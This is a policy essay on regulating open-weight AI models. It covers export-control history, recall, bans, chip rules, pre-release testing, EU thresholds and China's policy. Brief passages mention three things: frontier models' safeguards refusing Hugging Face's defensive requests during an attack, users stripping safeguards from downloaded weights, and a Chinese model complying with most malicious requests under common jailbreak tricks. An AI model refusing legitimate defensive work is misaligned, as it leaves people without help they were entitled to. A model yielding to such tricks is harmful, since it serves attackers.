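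President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in a 1985 directive, NSDD-189. It left the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and made classification the way to control research when national security required it. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. That covers a university group's new training method, but not the methods a company keeps to itself. The directive therefore doesn't cover most frontier AI research, and it doesn't oblige anyone to publish.

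Cryptography is the closest precedent, because the controlled item was software. Until the late 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies sold software with 40-bit keys abroad, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every key took 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as much work for the domestic version. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days.

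Strong encryption reached foreigners despite US export restrictions. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released his program PGP for free in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. His colleagues later exported its source code as printed books, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. The restrictions also left a security flaw in the United States. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys once required for export, which let attackers force a connection to use them.

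Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. A district judge ruled that source code is speech and that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it, and an appeals panel agreed in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before they did. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the policy debates after these lawsuits settled that governments can control intangible code. Export rules still cover code, but Bernstein's case ended without a final ruling on how far free speech protections limit them.

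Weights are a harder case than source code because no person writes them and nobody can read them as an argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court required such protections in film censorship in 1965. Censors had to decide quickly, and to stop a film they had to go to court and prove their case. An AI licensing office under the same rules could delay a release but would need evidence to block it.

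### Why nobody can recall published weights

Published weights are an ordinary file, and everyone who downloads it has a perfect copy. At a gigabit per second, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B take under two hours. If *N* people hold copies and each would delete theirs on request with probability *c*, the chance that no copy survives is

*c*^*N*

If a thousand people hold the information and each is independently 99% likely to comply with a restriction on publishing it, the chance that all of them comply is about 1 in 23,000. The people most likely to refuse are also the ones a government would be most worried about.

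Published model weights are hard to recall. In April 2024, a Microsoft team withdrew a model called WizardLM-2 about a day after publishing the weights, because it had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the files, and they reposted them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. A recall would have to cover modified versions too, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen series.

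Withdrawing an open model after release would still have some effect. The largest open models need expensive servers, so most people use them through hosting companies, which can stop offering a model. That would inconvenience casual users far more than a criminal gang that has its own hardware or uses a host in another country.

A government letter can lead a developer to withdraw a closed model, but it can't withdraw a model whose weights are already public. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra safeguards.

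### Banning open models

A ban could stop Americans from publishing weights or from using foreign ones. The officials who considered a ban in 2026 focused mostly on Chinese models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List a year earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions in July. Lawfare also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

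These tools are poorly suited to restricting downloads of model weights. The Entity List mainly controls what Americans send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a free file may send the company nothing. The main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody knows whether the exemption covers weights. Liability for hosts is more practical because there are few large hosts, but a download site abroad could ignore it.

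A ban on use would also take tools away from defenders. Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 during the July attack after the safeguards on frontier models blocked its requests for help, according to the Manhattan Institute.

Banning American publication now would leave attackers about as well equipped as before, because the strongest open models are Chinese. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight work would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. A narrower ban would make sense only if an American company were about to publish something far more capable than any existing open model. None of the leading closed developers has announced such a plan.

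In July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", that asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes this passage and counts two dozen signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Lawfare counted more than 230 besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, presumably because others had joined by then.

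### Export controls on weights, access and chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first American export control on model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It excluded any model whose weights were public, following the long-standing principle that American export rules don't cover published information. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the rule as reaching only a narrow class of models and leaving out most open development. A company could also avoid the control by publishing its model's weights, which would make them available to the countries the rule was meant to keep them from.

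Removing the exclusion would have required developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. Another Just Security article says this would destroy the core of open access, and that such controls do little about misuse inside the country.

The Biden rule barely operated. The Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce it, then formally abolished it in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule removes the control on weights. But the June letters to Anthropic show that officials can still act against a single company. In those letters, officials relied on powers over emerging technologies and military intelligence uses. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a hosted model as an export.

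Acting by letter is fast, but it hurts American companies. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned about depending on a country that can "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A foreign company that shares this worry has a good reason to choose open-weight models, and the best of those come from China. Strict control of closed models can therefore increase demand for open ones, which nobody can control.

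The November rule moves the control from models to computing power. Chinese companies could already not buy the best American chips freely, but they could rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an Nvidia H100 it is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit comes to

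12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Meta used up to 16,000 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, which 760 similar chips could supply in less than five months. A 760-chip limit would stop a Chinese company from renting a frontier-sized cluster in one place, but it would still allow the company to train an efficient model like V3.

This approach has a better chance of working than controls on weights, since chips are physical, expensive and scarce. Khawam also thinks export controls can still work if they apply at the right points. But the rule depends on data centres knowing who owns their customers, which smugglers and shell companies will try to hide. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also doubts the rule's legal basis. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing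 power was not an export, and had asked Congress to extend its authority by law. And chip controls slow every Chinese developer, open or closed, without affecting whether they publish what they make.

### Testing before release

Pre-release testing would let a government find a dangerous capability while the developer can still withhold the weights. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary version and ruled out mandatory licensing. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a classified benchmark determines which models qualify.

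Officials finalised the AI vetting framework on 3 August and presented it to companies the next day, but did not publish it. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Officials told the companies this at the meeting, according to the Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

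The exemption for open models is an odd choice for a safety programme because it covers the releases that can't be undone. There are practical reasons for it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has no obligation to send its weights to Washington, and testing only American open models would put them at a disadvantage. Open models also trail closed ones by months, so reviewers will probably have seen similar capabilities already. But an open model without safeguards poses different risks from a closed model with working ones, even if they score the same. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that this doesn't justify exempting open models from reducing their risks.

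The government can test public weights without the developer's cooperation. In July, its testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The government can use such tests to warn hospitals and banks about what attackers can now download, but the tests come too late to prevent a release.

Mandatory testing has some support in Congress. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would cover developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says these companies would have to publish their risk assessments before each release and admit independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft requires disclosure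 but leaves the decision to release with the company. It also exempts developers with less revenue, which could still publish a dangerous model.

### Europe's rules and the compute threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates open models more directly than any American rule. Under Article 53, developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare most of the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires, but they must still follow copyright law and summarise their training data. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

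The table compares that threshold with the one in the abandoned American rule. The figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Training operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (US, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

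Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch's index but falls below the European threshold, while Llama, a much weaker model, is above it. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. But as methods improve, any fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

The Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, including Chinese companies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw or recall a model. For a model with public weights, such an order might remove it from European hosts and products, but copies on people's own machines would remain.

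### Disclosure by companies that use Chinese models

In November 2026 the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder measure. US companies would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. The requirement would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. Airbnb replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the few Chinese ones through approved American providers. It was unclear whether the idea would become a formal rule.

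Customers might reasonably want to know which American products use Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. But disclosure wouldn't restrict publication, and criminals wouldn't comply. Officials would also have to decide when a model derived from a Chinese one counts as Chinese. NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Weighs 'Name And Shame' Plan For US Firms* notes that the American company Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi, and customers may not know which model such a product is built on. Being named may not embarrass companies much either, since a US government website has used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

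### Encouraging American releases

Other proposals try to make American open models more attractive. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to their use and work with American companies to remove them. It would also require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". Rep. Gabe Evans's office announced in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026) that a House subcommittee had approved the bill on 1 September and that the full committee would consider it next. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

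The bill would not oblige any company to publish a model. The Manhattan Institute proposes securing that commitment in exchange for protection from antitrust law, which American laboratories want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The laboratories would agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

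Choosing which models to release is difficult. Leading Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by only a few months. An American model much older than that would lose to a free Chinese one, while a newer one would compete with products the company still sells and might be too dangerous to publish. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. A company could refuse to release a model in exchange for legal protection whenever it expected to lose more in sales than the protection was worth, and a developer with a large lead would have the most to lose. Evaluators would also face pressure to pass a model when its scheduled release was due.

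### What China allows

No American or European rule can stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights on a Chinese server, so China's policy matters more than any of these proposals while its developers lead in open models. The Chinese government currently encourages publication. In its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan, the State Council called for support for open-source communities and suggested that universities give students credit for open-source contributions. Global Times describes China's approach as open and inclusive, and accuses the United States of trying to turn open source into a geopolitical weapon.

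China also has political and commercial reasons for this approach. Free models win foreign users for companies that can't easily sell a closed service abroad, and they make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Those reasons could disappear if a Chinese developer took the lead, because it would then have as much to lose from publishing as OpenAI has now. The government has the power to intervene. In 2020 it restricted exports of recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Chinese officials might also restrict a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, since an outbreak abroad could spread to China. An agreement limited to such models would be far easier to negotiate than one on open weights in general, although each country would have to trust the other's tests.

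### Measuring whether a restriction works

The November chip rule offers an early test. If it works, Chinese developers should have less computing power to train models from 2027, and the open-weight lag should grow. Epoch AI could compare Chinese developers that relied on rented foreign chips with those that mostly used their own. If the lag grew only among the renters, that would be good evidence that the rule caused it.

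Researchers could study recalling a released model by using a harmless one. A developer could withdraw an old open model, ask hosts and users to delete it, and pay a team to look for surviving copies after a week, a month and a year. The team would certainly find some, so it would be more useful to measure how much harder they had become to find and run. That would show whether withdrawal keeps a model from unskilled people for long enough to matter.

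For pre-release testing, the White House would have to publish at least how many models it reviewed, how many developers changed or delayed a release as a result, and which open models later reached the same capabilities. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the exemption for open models has allowed any dangerous releases. A court would have to settle the free-speech question, and is unlikely to do so until an American developer with public weights sues, as Bernstein did.
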